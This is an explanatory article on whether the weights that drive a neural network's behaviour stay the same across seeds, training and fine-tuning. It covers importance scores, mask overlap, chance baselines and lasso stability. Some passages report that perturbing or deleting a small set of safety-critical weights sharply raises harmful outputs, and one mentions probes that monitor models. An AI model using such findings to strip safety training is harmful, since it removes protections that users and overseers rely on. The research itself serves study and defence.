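# Do the weights that drive a neural network's behaviour stay the same across seeds, training and fine-tuning?

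## What it means for a few weights to matter, and for them to stay the same

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through layers of simple processing units called neurons. Each connection between two neurons has a strength, which is a number called a weight. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of weights. Training sets these weights, and they largely determine what the network does with any input. Researchers have found that one particular behaviour, such as closing a quotation correctly or refusing a dangerous request, can depend on a small share of the weights. Whether the same weights still drive that behaviour after the network changes depends on the kind of change and on what "the same" means.

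### Weights, training and seeds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, describes training as a process that adjusts the weights repeatedly on the basis of examples. The weights of a layer sit in grids of numbers, or matrices, so every weight has an address: this layer, this matrix, this row, this column. (The word "parameter" covers weights plus a few other learned numbers, and in practice people use the two almost interchangeably.)

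At each training step, the software runs the network on a batch of examples, measures how far its outputs are from the target, calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. For a language model, the target is usually the next token (a word or piece of a word). In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained a family of small language models for 143,000 steps each, with about two million tokens per step. They saved 154 copies of the weights, called checkpoints, in every run: one before the first step, ten at doubling intervals up to step 512, and one every thousand steps after that. Each checkpoint is a complete model that a researcher can run, examine, or continue training.

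Before the first training step, the software sets the weights to random values. It draws them from a generator that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long stream of random-looking numbers. Bethard (2022) explains in *We need to talk about random seeds* that the same generator may also determine which examples go into which batch, and which neurons are temporarily switched off in a training technique called dropout.

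One seed can control all of this, or there can be several. The small model described in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) has seed 43 for its configuration, 43022 for its starting weights and 43023 for the randomness of training, and its developers warn that the three are not interchangeable. So "trained from another seed" can mean new starting weights, or the same starting weights with the data in a new order, depending on which seed the experimenter changed. *PolyPythias* has ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and each run has both its own starting weights and its own batches.

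Reusing a seed does not guarantee the same network either. Bethard notes that the software library TensorFlow has a history of giving different results from identical seeds, especially on graphics processors. Even tiny differences can matter. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) repeated an earlier experiment in which flipping a single bit in the starting weights made the final networks disagree as much as fully separate runs do, though the effect depended on the length of training.

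Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge and varied dataset, and it produces a base model. Fine-tuning trains the base model's weights further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and developers reward the good ones.

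A real model goes through more stages than these two. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained their base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then added a stage for long documents. They trained the version that reasons step by step further, first with SFT, next on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. They released the final models and also the intermediate checkpoints, which outsiders need to follow a set of weights from start to finish.

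### How a few weights can carry one behaviour

For any one input, many of a network's billions of weights have no effect on the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. First, a common type of neuron outputs zero unless its input rises above a threshold, and when it outputs zero, the weights leading out of it have no effect because they are multiplied by zero. Second, other weights respond only to a particular pattern in the signal from the previous layer and contribute nothing when that pattern is absent. A behaviour covers a family of similar inputs, so the weights that matter for it are the ones that are active on those inputs and whose activity reaches the output.

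The direct way to test whether a weight matters is to ablate it, which means setting it to zero and seeing what changes. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) define a weight as mattering on exactly those inputs where ablating it changes the model's predictions. They run the model on the same text with and without the weight ablated, and compare the predictions token by token. In the four small models they examined, the effects of individual weights on average prediction error spanned about four orders of magnitude, so importance is a matter of degree. One weight can also take part in many computations and contribute differently to each. For example, a weight that is important for closing quotations may also contribute to other predictions.

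The clearest worked example comes from OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models on Python code, where text that opens with a single or double quotation mark must close with the same type. They then removed everything the model did not need for this task, leaving 12 units joined by 9 weights. In an early layer, one signal becomes positive at any opening quotation mark, and a second becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. Later, an attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text. The model then predicts the matching mark.

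This example is tidier than most of those that follow. Gao and colleagues forced most of the weights to zero during training, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest models. In a dense model of comparable skill, the circuits for the same kinds of task were roughly 16 times larger.

Dense models show the same unevenness, though. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) deleted the weights that scored highest for producing harmful text, and harmful output fell sharply. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights from each part of the network, matched for size, had almost no effect. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added random noise to the 1% of weights it ranked as most critical to safety in an eight-billion-parameter Llama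 3 model. The success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 15.3% to 59.1%. With noise on a random 1% of weights, the rate was 15.6%. One percent of eight billion is 80 million, so "few" here means a small share of the weights, which can be a large number.

Importance comes in degrees, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. They score each weight's importance to the behaviour, by one of several methods, and keep the highest-ranked weights as the important subset. They usually record this subset as a mask, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight, where a one means that the weight belongs to the subset. The share of ones is the mask's density. If the mask for four weights is 1, 0, 0, 1, the first and last weights belong to the subset and the density is 50%. Real masks are often much sparser, and Qi and colleagues' density of 1% is typical.

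What the ones are for depends on the job. They can mark weights to keep, to delete or to protect. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes pruning, the practice of shrinking a model by setting weights to zero, as the problem of choosing a mask for each matrix so that the output stays close to the original. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, use a mask to freeze weights during fine-tuning. At each step, for each weight,

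new value = old value + (1 − m) × update,

where m is the weight's entry in the mask. If m is 1 the update vanishes and the weight stays put; if m is 0 it trains as usual. They apply the mask to the final update, after the training algorithm has done all its arithmetic, because that algorithm also shrinks every weight slightly at each step and would otherwise move the supposedly frozen ones.

### Three different comparisons

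Checking whether an important subset of weights has stayed the same means comparing two masks. The interpretation depends on how the two networks are related, and people often conflate three different relations.

If someone trains a network twice from different seeds, there is no obvious reason for the weight at a given position, such as layer 3, row 40, column 7, to play the same role both times. The two weights start as unrelated random numbers, and nothing in training ties one to the other. The neurons in a layer also have no natural order, since shuffling them along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes.

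Within a single training run, each position in the network refers to the same connection at every checkpoint. The weight there at step 100,000 is the weight from step 50,000 plus fifty thousand small updates. If the set of important weights differs between the two checkpoints, either importance has moved from some connections to others or the measurement is unreliable.

Fine-tuning also starts from shared weights, since the fine-tuned model begins as an exact copy of the finished one. It is then trained on new data, often with a new objective. There is no sharp line between fine-tuning and an ordinary training run. For example, Ettinger and colleagues continued training the same model when they switched from general pretraining data to their mathematics-heavy mix.

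Some pairs of networks fall between these cases. Ettinger and colleagues made several models from the same Olmo 3 base, including one for step-by-step reasoning and one for quick replies. Because these models share a base, their addresses correspond in a way that the addresses of two independently started networks don't. Addresses also correspond between two runs that share their starting weights and differ only in the order of the data.

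Evidence from one comparison does not carry over to another. For example, little overlap between seeds is not a reason to avoid freezing a set of weights while fine-tuning one model, and even if a set stays exactly the same during fine-tuning, that does not justify pruning a newly trained network with the old mask.

### Position, role and behaviour

"Staying the same" is also ambiguous because it can refer to a weight's position, its role or the network's behaviour. A weight's position is its location in the network. Its role is what it contributes to the computation, such as linking the quotation-mark detector to the attention head that uses its output. The behaviour is what the network observably does, such as closing a quotation with the right mark.

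Suppose neuron 985 detects quotation marks in one network, and neuron 212 does so in a second network trained from a different seed. Both networks close every quotation correctly, but the weights that matter for this are in different places.

A mask records only positions, so comparing masks would show a change here even though the role and the behaviour both stayed the same. Masks could also match even though a role had not lasted, because a weight could stay in the top 1% while the computation around it changed. Behaviour can last even when a role does not. For example, a network might keep closing quotations correctly by another method that needs no detector.

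A role also does not always belong to a single weight. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a network's parameters have no obvious division into parts. Their method splits each matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which can spread across many entries. In the attention layers of the small language model they studied, a piece typically spans several heads. If a network is organised this way, a role belongs to a pattern across many entries, and a list of individual weights describes it only roughly.

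Whether a behaviour stays the same also depends on how it is measured, so a claim that it did should specify the test. Jordan trained 60,000 image classifiers on a standard collection of small photographs, changing only the random seed. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, and Jordan estimated that their true accuracy on new images of the same kind hardly differed. However, only 36.2% of them classified one particular photograph correctly, so networks with nearly the same overall accuracy can still give different answers for the same image.

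### Who needs the answer

Qi and colleagues propose protecting a model's safety training by freezing the weights most critical to it while users fine-tune the rest for a new task. Lin and colleagues dispute an assumption behind methods that freeze a fixed set of weights, which is that the weights identified as important at the start stay important. If importance shifts to other weights, fine-tuning can change the weights that now matter while the method protects ones that no longer do.

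People who edit or prune a model face a problem when the model later changes. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote by hand the part of a small model involved in predicting emotions. Edits like this, and deletions of weights that produce harmful text, change weights at particular positions in the network. If the developer later fine-tunes the model or replaces it with one trained from scratch, someone must decide whether to apply the old edit again or repeat the search for the relevant weights. If the replacement has a different architecture, the old positions may not exist.

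*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes a "versioning problem" for interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a network produces its outputs. Their findings reliably apply only to the specific model instance they tested. A company can update a commercial model without announcing it, and even further pretraining on similar data can change a model's internal state abruptly. Downloadable weights let researchers keep studying one fixed version, but a finding about that version may not hold for its successor.

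These researchers often need only a role to last. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals to detect something such as a false statement or an attempt to hijack the model through its input. Monitoring a model with probes takes few resources, but *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman, 2026) observes that probes require retraining when the model is upgraded. Retraining takes little work when the original labelled examples are available, and is then usually better than moving the old probe to the upgraded model. Moving the probe becomes attractive when those examples are gone, or when privacy rules or an outside vendor prevent access to them.

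## Scoring weights and measuring the overlap of two sets

Researchers do not agree on how to score a weight's importance. The common scores measure different properties and can rank different weights highest in the same model. An overlap figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which score produced the two masks.

### What the scores measure

Most scores start from the loss, written L, which is the model's average error on a chosen set of examples. The most direct score is the measured change in loss under ablation:

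ΔL = L(with w set to zero) − L(with w in place).

A large positive value means that the model does worse without the weight. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) point out in *SNIP* that scoring every weight this way takes one pass over the data per weight, plus one for the intact network. For an eight-billion-parameter model, that is eight billion passes. The other scores approximate this measurement, or something close to it, with less computation.

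Magnitude, |w|, is the score that takes the least compute. It assumes that a large weight has a large effect on the signal passing through it. It uses no data, so it ranks the weights the same way whether the behaviour being studied is refusing a dangerous request or closing a quotation. A magnitude mask therefore describes the network as a whole and can't single out one behaviour.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, multiply the magnitude by the strength of the signal that the weight receives. Their score, Wanda, is

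|w| × ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the norm of the input: the square root of the sum of its squared values over all tokens in a sample of text. A small weight on a strong input can change a neuron's output more than a large weight on a faint one, and large language models do have a few internal signals about 100 times stronger than typical ones. Sun and colleagues measured the inputs on 128 stretches of text and then deleted half the weights in LLaMA-7B's main matrices. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.68 to 7.26 when they chose the weights by Wanda, and to 17.29 when they chose by magnitude.

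Other scores use the gradient, ∂L/∂w, which is the slope of the loss: how fast L rises as w increases slightly. Lee and colleagues use it to approximate ablation. They attach a switch to each weight, equal to 1 when the connection is present and 0 when it is absent, and calculate how fast the loss changes as the switch starts to move away from 1. The answer is the weight times its gradient, so the SNIP score is

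|w · ∂L/∂w|,

which is how *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes it out. One forward and one backward pass through the network give this number for all the weights at once. Lee and colleagues designed SNIP for networks that have not yet begun training, but the same product exists at any stage.

In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) apply the product to trained language models and keep its sign. Their weight-adjusted gradient is −w · ∂L/∂w. They prove that it measures how sensitive the loss is to a relative change in w: if w grows by 1%, the loss changes by about 1% of w · ∂L/∂w.

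Relative change is a sensible measure because weights have no fixed scale. Suppose a neuron outputs zero when its total input is negative and passes positive totals through unchanged. If its incoming weights and bias are multiplied by ten and its outgoing weights are divided by ten, the network still computes the same function. The incoming weights now score ten times higher by magnitude and a hundred times lower by squared gradient, while the product w · ∂L/∂w is unchanged. A magnitude mask can therefore change during training even if the network's function does not.

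Some scores leave out the weight's own value. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, compare two of them. One averages a weight's gradient g over the examples and takes the size of the result. The other averages the squared gradients, which gives the diagonal of the Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitive a model is to each of its parameters. A simple identity connects them:

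mean of g² = (mean of g)² + variance of g.

If a weight's gradient is large but flips sign from one example to the next, its Fisher score is high and its mean gradient is close to zero.

Second-order saliency brings in the curvature h, the rate at which the gradient itself changes as w changes. Expanding the loss around the current weight gives

ΔL ≈ −w · ∂L/∂w + ½hw².

In a well-trained network the average gradient is close to zero, so the first term is also close to zero and the score is ½hw². The full table of curvatures, the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of weights, so it is too big to compute for a large model. Researchers usually use only the entries that pair a weight with itself, and often estimate those from the Fisher information.

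An update mask marks every weight whose stored value differs before and after a stage of training. It records change, though people sometimes read it as a list of important weights. Sehanobish and Lovering show how much change and importance can differ. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's own weights and trains small extra matrices alongside them. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, they let SFT change only 50,000 randomly chosen entries of those matrices. Although this made the update mask random, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 61.6%, against 62.4% with the full set of extra matrices. An update mask can also miss changes, because some number formats round very small updates away.

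### A worked example with four weights

Suppose that a network has four weights, A to D, and that the test data consist of two examples.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of w | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Norm of its input | 0.5 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Gradient on example 1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| Gradient on example 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Curvature h | 0.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

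Suppose also that the loss is exactly quadratic in each weight, so that −w · ∂L/∂w + ½hw² is the true change in loss from ablating any one weight. The scores are then as follows.

| Score | A | B | C | D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | A |
| Wanda | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | B |
| SNIP | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | D |
| Fisher | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.36 | C |
| Second-order | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 | B |
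| Loss change when ablated | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.02 | −0.4 | B |

Each of the four weights ranks first under at least one score. A is large but receives a weak input. B is modest in size but receives the strongest input, and removing it does the most damage. C has large gradients that cancel each other out, and it is so small that removing it has little effect.

D ranks highest under SNIP, yet ablating it lowers the loss by 0.4, so the network does better without it. SNIP's absolute value hides this. Lee and colleagues discard the sign on purpose because they want to keep any connection that strongly influences an untrained network. Someone looking for the weights that produce a behaviour in a finished model would want to know that D works against that behaviour.

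The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. For C, averaging the two gradients first gives a SNIP score of 0, but taking the absolute value for each example and then averaging gives 0.2, which would tie it with A. Papers often specify this detail only in their code.

If the network takes one step of plain gradient descent on both examples together, A, B and D move, but C does not because its gradients cancel. The update mask is therefore 1, 1, 0, 1. It leaves out C, the weight with the highest Fisher score, and includes a weight whose removal would improve the network.

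### How much the scores disagree in real networks

Datta and colleagues show that scoring criteria disagree about which weights matter by masking the weights each criterion selects. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, they masked about 1,500 weights, roughly one in two million, chosen by weight-adjusted gradient. Performance fell to nearly zero on most of their tests of coding, mathematics and common sense. Masking the same number of weights chosen by value alone or by gradient alone did far less harm. When they masked 8,000 weights chosen by weight-adjusted gradient in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, it answered an easy division problem by repeating one name over and over. The model still solved the problem when they chose the 8,000 weights by either of the other two criteria.

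So scoring by the product identified critical weights that scoring by either factor alone missed. The proof about relative change doesn't fully explain this, because it covers small changes and deleting a weight is a 100% change, so the experiment is the stronger evidence.

Weight size and gradient size fail as separate scores partly because they tend to rank weights in opposite orders. In *Pay Attention to Small Weights*, Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) found that during fine-tuning the largest gradients mostly fall on small weights. They took the 0.01% of weights with the largest gradients in several layers of a large image model. The median size of these weights was between 0.9% and 7% of the largest weight among the 80% with the smallest gradients. The pattern was weaker in a smaller model and in early training from scratch.

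Ranking weights by gradient does not simply reverse their ranking by magnitude. Even the smallest 10% of weights did not include all of the top 0.001% by gradient. Zhou and colleagues then built a training method that updates only small weights and leaves over 80% of the large ones unchanged. An update mask from such a run mostly reflects the rule for which weights could change.

The effect of a disagreement between scores depends on the task. Sehanobish and Lovering used mean gradient and Fisher scores to choose 10,000 LoRA entries for reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Accuracy was 64.2% with the mean-gradient entries, 63.2% with the Fisher entries and 9.8% with random ones. They then fine-tuned 5,000 entries of a larger model on reasoning examples and tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Accuracy was 43.3% with the mean-gradient entries and 41.1% with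 random ones. The Fisher entries gave 31.1%, slightly below the model's 31.6% before fine-tuning.

Scoring methods can also agree closely. *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (2025) compares plain magnitude with CHITA, a much more elaborate way of choosing which weights to delete, and finds the two masks almost identical. A complicated formula may still rank weights mainly by their size.

None of the approximations is reliable for large changes to the weights. In *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) rounded all the weights of a one-billion-parameter Llama model to 4-bit numbers and compared the rise in loss with the prediction. The gradient term predicted a rise of 0.0009, and the curvature term was smaller still. The loss rose by 0.100, more than a hundred times the gradient term's prediction. For some single layers, the formula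 predicted that the loss would fall, but it rose.

Hu and colleagues then moved the weights only part of the way towards their rounded values. At a thousandth of the distance, the gradient term alone was nearly right, but at a tenth it was too small by a factor of eleven. Rounding a billion weights at once is a much bigger disturbance than removing one, so we can't infer the error for a single ablation from these figures. They are relevant to deleting a whole subset, where the sum of individual scores is a poor guide to the effect of removing all its weights together. The only dependable check is to remove the subset and measure the effect.

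### Where to draw the line

To set the cut-off, the researcher has to choose a density and decide which weights to rank together. A global cut-off uses one ranking of all the weights in the network, while a per-layer cut-off selects the same share of weights from each layer.

In the four-weight example, suppose that A and D belong to one layer and B and C to another. If we keep the top half by magnitude, a global cut-off selects A and D, while a per-layer cut-off selects A and B. Half of the set differs even though both cut-offs use the same scores.

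The effect is clear in real models. When Sun and colleagues deleted half of LLaMA-7B's weights by magnitude, comparing weights within each layer gave a perplexity of 17.29 (quoted above), comparing only those that feed the same output gave 13.41, and comparing only those that share an input gave 8.86. In the last case, Wanda gives the same mask as magnitude, because the competing weights all have the same input norm, so the norm doesn't affect their ranking. The advantage of ranking per output did not carry over to the image classifiers they tried, so no single grouping is best for every model.

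A global cut-off can also concentrate the set in a few layers. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, 99% of the LoRA entries that Sehanobish and Lovering selected lay in the first five layers. A per-layer cut-off would have spread the set across the layers by including many later-layer entries with much lower scores.

Some weights will score just above or just below any cut-off. In a model with eight billion weights and a 1% cut-off, the weight ranked 80,000,000th is in the set and the next one is out, though their scores may differ only in the sixth decimal place. Slightly different test data can swap them. Many weights will move in or out of the set if the cut-off falls where scores are crowded, but the set will be stable if it consists of a few weights that score far above the rest.

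For this reason, two rankings can correlate almost perfectly and still give noticeably different masks. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) scored whole rows of weights, where a row is all the weights that produce one output number. One of their methods was integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. They ran it on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with 8 text samples and again with 128. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.965, where 1 means identical order, but the masks covering 30% of the rows had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.756, so about 14% of each set was missing from the other. Rank correlation averages over every row, including the many that rank too far from the 30% cutoff to move in or out of the mask.

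A simple precaution is to repeat the comparison at several cut-offs, say 0.5%, 1% and 2%. If nearly all the weights that drop out of the 1% set appear in the other model's 2% set, most of the apparent change comes from small shifts in rank around the cut-off.

### From two masks to one number

The one-sided overlap of a set of weights S with another set T is the share of S that is also in T. When the sets differ in size, the overlap of S with T generally differs from that of T with S. If S contains 1% of the weights and T contains 10%, including all of S, then 100% of S is in T but only 10% of T is in S.

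Jaccard overlap avoids the choice of direction. Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2026), in *One Loop, Two Gains*, define it as the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|.

It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. In the example of the 1% set inside the 10% set, it is 0.1.

For two sets of equal size the measures convert exactly. Let each contain k weights and let x be the one-sided overlap. The sets share xk weights. Together they cover k + k − xk = (2 − x)k, because adding the two sizes counts the shared weights twice. Dividing gives

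J = x / (2 − x), and in the other direction x = 2J / (1 + J).

A Jaccard of 0.45 therefore corresponds to x = 0.90 / 1.45, so about 62% of each set is shared, which is more than half even though the Jaccard is below 0.5. Comparing one paper's Jaccard with another's one-sided overlap makes the first paper's overlap look smaller than it is. Some papers also report the Jaccard of three or more sets, which is usually lower than any of the pairwise values.

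Hamming distance counts the positions where two masks differ. Tscheschner and colleagues prefer Jaccard because it ignores the many positions where both masks have a zero, which Hamming distance counts as agreement. For two sets of equal density d, the share of differing positions is 2d(1 − x), where x is the fraction of each set that is also in the other. Two 1% masks with no weight in common therefore still agree on 98% of positions. *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* uses Hamming distance for its near-identical masks, but this objection doesn't undermine its finding, because it compares them with random masks at the same sparsity, which differ far more.

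A single overlap score for the whole network can hide large differences between its parts. *Routing the Lottery* (2026) calculates Jaccard overlap both for the whole network and for each layer, and it would be good if more papers did the same.

### How much overlap chance produces

If T consists of weights drawn at random, each member of S has a probability of being in T equal to T's density. The expected one-sided overlap is therefore T's density, whatever the size of S. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) uses the same ratio, the number of selected weights over the total, as the chance level for a related kind of overlap, and checks it by plotting it against random masks.

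The Jaccard index expected by chance is very nearly d / (2 − d), where d is the fraction of weights kept. Tscheschner and colleagues write it in terms of sparsity, s = 1 − d, as (1 − s) / (1 + s), and get 0.0256 for masks that keep 5% of the weights. For networks that started from identical weights but trained on differently selected images, they found final Jaccard values roughly ten times that high. At that level, two masks share about 40% of their kept weights, compared with 5% by chance.

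To put sets of different densities on one scale, subtract the chance level and divide by the largest improvement over chance that was possible:

corrected overlap = (x − d) / (1 − d).

The result is 1 for identical sets, 0 on average for random ones, and negative when two sets overlap less than expected by chance. For sets of equal size, it matches the index in Kuncheva's *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, which addresses the similar problem of whether a procedure for selecting useful input variables picks the same ones when it runs again. If the sizes differ, S should be the smaller set and d the density of the larger, because otherwise a score of 1 may be unreachable.

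The same raw figure of 60% shared looks very different at different densities:

| Density of both sets | Chance one-sided overlap | Chance Jaccard | 60% shared, as a multiple of chance | Corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.005 | 60 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.026 | 12 | 0.58 |
| 37% | 37% | 0.227 | 1.6 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.333 | 1.2 | 0.20 |

A 60% overlap is strong evidence that the same positions matter in both networks when each set contains 1% of the weights. It is weaker evidence when each set contains 37%, because chance alone would produce most of that overlap.

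The correction changes how to interpret published results. On two eight-billion-parameter models, Eswar and colleagues report a mean pairwise Jaccard of about 0.63 to 0.68 among three gradient-based and related methods, each selecting 30% of rows. At that level, 77% to 81% of each set is shared, and the corrected overlap is about 0.68 to 0.73. One of the three methods combines the rankings of the other two, which raises the average. Among scores based on weight size and signal strength, the lowest Jaccard was 0.37, which corresponds to 54% shared but a corrected overlap of only 0.34.

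Chance overlap also varies around its average, and the hypergeometric distribution gives the spread. This is the distribution for drawing without replacement, like counting the red balls in a handful taken from an urn. With N weights in total, the probability that random sets of sizes a and b share exactly m weights is

P(m) = C(b, m) · C(N − b, a − m) / C(N, a),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. The average is ab/N.

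In the four-weight example, the top two weights by magnitude are A and D, and the top two by Wanda are B and D. The pairs share one of their two weights, which is the average overlap for random pairs. Two random pairs would be identical one time in six, so even a perfect match would be weak evidence in such a small network.

Language models have the opposite problem, because they are so large that almost any real overlap passes a significance test. Two random 1% sets in a model with eight billion weights share 800,000 weights on average, or 1% of each set, with a standard deviation of about 900. An overlap of 1.01% would be nine standard deviations above chance but too small to matter. At this scale, overlaps should therefore be judged by their corrected size rather than their statistical significance.

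A more serious weakness is that the hypergeometric baseline treats every position in the network as equally likely, but scores are often much higher in some layers than in others. If a network has ten layers of equal size, and two sets that each contain 1% of its weights lie entirely in the first layer, then each set fills 10% of that layer. Choosing both sets at random within the layer would give an expected overlap of 10%. That is ten times the global baseline of 1%, even though the weights within the layer were chosen at random.

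A baseline matched layer by layer corrects this. If the sets contain a and b weights in a layer of n weights, they share ab/n weights there by chance, on average. Adding these up over all layers and dividing by the size of S gives the matched chance level, which replaces d in the correction. Shuffling each mask within its layers many times gives the same average and also shows the spread. It makes sense to treat each matrix as a separate layer, since scores also differ between the matrices of one layer. Even that may be too coarse for Wanda, because one very strong input raises the score of every weight attached to it, and this alone can make two masks share whole columns.

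Eswar and colleagues used a layer-matched control when they deleted the 30% of rows in the Llama model that each method ranked as least important. A good method should leave perplexity low. Deleting the rows chosen by integrated gradients gave a perplexity of 98. Deleting the same number of rows from each layer at random gave 1,301, so the choice of rows within each layer mattered. A second method, which passes relevance scores backwards through the network, gave 830, but its layer-matched random control gave 459. On this test, the second method's ranking was useful only for deciding how many rows to delete from each layer.

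### What to report

Anyone who publishes or relies on an overlap figure needs five pieces of information:

- The score: its formula, whether it applies to single weights or whole rows, and whether averaging comes before or after taking the absolute value.
- The data: which examples, how many, and which loss.
- The cut-off: the share of weights kept, and whether they compete across the network, within a layer or within a row.
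- The density of each mask, overall and by layer.
- The chance level, preferably matched layer by layer, next to the raw overlap.

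## Does the method find the same set twice in an unchanged model?

The overlap between two models' important subsets depends on how much the models differ and on how reliably the method finds the same set in one model. Suppose the top 1% of weights for refusing dangerous requests overlaps 60% with the top 1% after fine-tuning. If two different samples of dangerous requests, both scored on the original model, also give sets that overlap only 60%, there is no evidence that fine-tuning changed which weights matter. If those sets overlap 95%, fine-tuning probably did change them.

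The first thing to measure is repeatability, which is how much the sets overlap when the model and method stay the same and only the probe data (the examples used to compute the scores) change. This takes a second round of scoring but no training. Statisticians have long studied the same problem in methods that select useful input variables, or features. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, call such a method unstable if a small change in the data leads to large changes in the features it selects. A method can be unstable in this sense even when it works as intended.

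### Two thermometers

Suppose a shop wants to predict its ice-cream sales from two thermometers that hang side by side. Linear regression multiplies each thermometer's readings by a coefficient, β₁ or β₂, and adds the results. The lasso is a form of regression that also penalises large coefficients. It minimises

sum of squared errors + λ(|β₁| + |β₂|),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, and the predictors with nonzero coefficients are the selected set.

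In this example, each thermometer's readings are scaled so that their squares sum to 1, the correlation between the two thermometers is 0.99, and λ = 0.4. The sum of reading times sales, c₁ for the first thermometer and c₂ for the second, measures how well each one tracks sales. If the lasso uses only the first thermometer, the best coefficient is β₁ = c₁ − λ/2. The lasso leaves out the second as long as c₂ − 0.99β₁, the part of sales that it could still explain, is at most λ/2 = 0.2.

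| | c₁ | c₂ | β₁ | β₂ | Left for the other thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample of days | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.98 − 0.792 = 0.188 |
| Second sample of days | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 − 0.792 = 0.188 |

A shift of 0.02 in two numbers replaces the whole selected set, so the Jaccard overlap is 0. The predictions hardly change, because the two thermometers give almost the same readings. The relation between temperature and sales is also unchanged.

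More data sometimes solves the problem, and *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) gives a test for when it does, called the irrepresentable condition. To apply it, we reconstruct each predictor that has no effect of its own as closely as possible from the predictors that do have one. We then add up the coefficients of each reconstruction, reversing the sign of any that belongs to a predictor with a negative effect. If every total lies strictly between −1 and 1, the lasso finds exactly the right set once it has enough data and a suitable penalty. The condition is also necessary, apart from a technicality about totals of exactly 1.

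If only the first thermometer really drives sales, the total for the second is 0.99, which meets the condition so narrowly that the lasso will often select the wrong thermometer in small samples. Suppose instead that two uncorrelated predictors both raise sales, and that a third, irrelevant one equals 0.6 times their sum, plus noise. Its total is 1.2, so the condition fails and no amount of data makes the lasso reliable. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) notes that highly correlated variables can easily break the condition. More generally, *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) proves that an algorithm that encourages sparsity cannot be stable, under a worst-case definition of stability.

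The comparison with the lasso is weaker for methods that score each weight separately, such as SNIP and Wanda. In the lasso, once one thermometer is chosen, the other adds little and is left out. Under SNIP or Wanda, two weights with near-identical roles would get near-identical scores, so usually both would be in the set or both would be out. Instability in these methods comes mainly from weights that score close to the cut-off. Methods that search for the smallest set that can do a job are more like the lasso, because dropping duplicates makes the set smaller.

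### Keeping what is chosen often

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, use this instability to decide which variables to keep. They run the selection method on a random half of the data and repeat this with new random halves, about 100 times in practice. They then keep the variables selected in more than a threshold fraction of the runs. Thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 tend to give very similar results.

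Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on data about vitamin production in a bacterium, with 115 samples and 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of 4,082 genes so that only the remaining six could carry information. The ordinary lasso, with its penalty chosen by cross-validation, selected 14 of the shuffled genes. When genes were ranked by how often they were selected, at least four of the six real genes stood out clearly. When the penalty on each gene was also varied at random, all six ranked above every shuffled gene.

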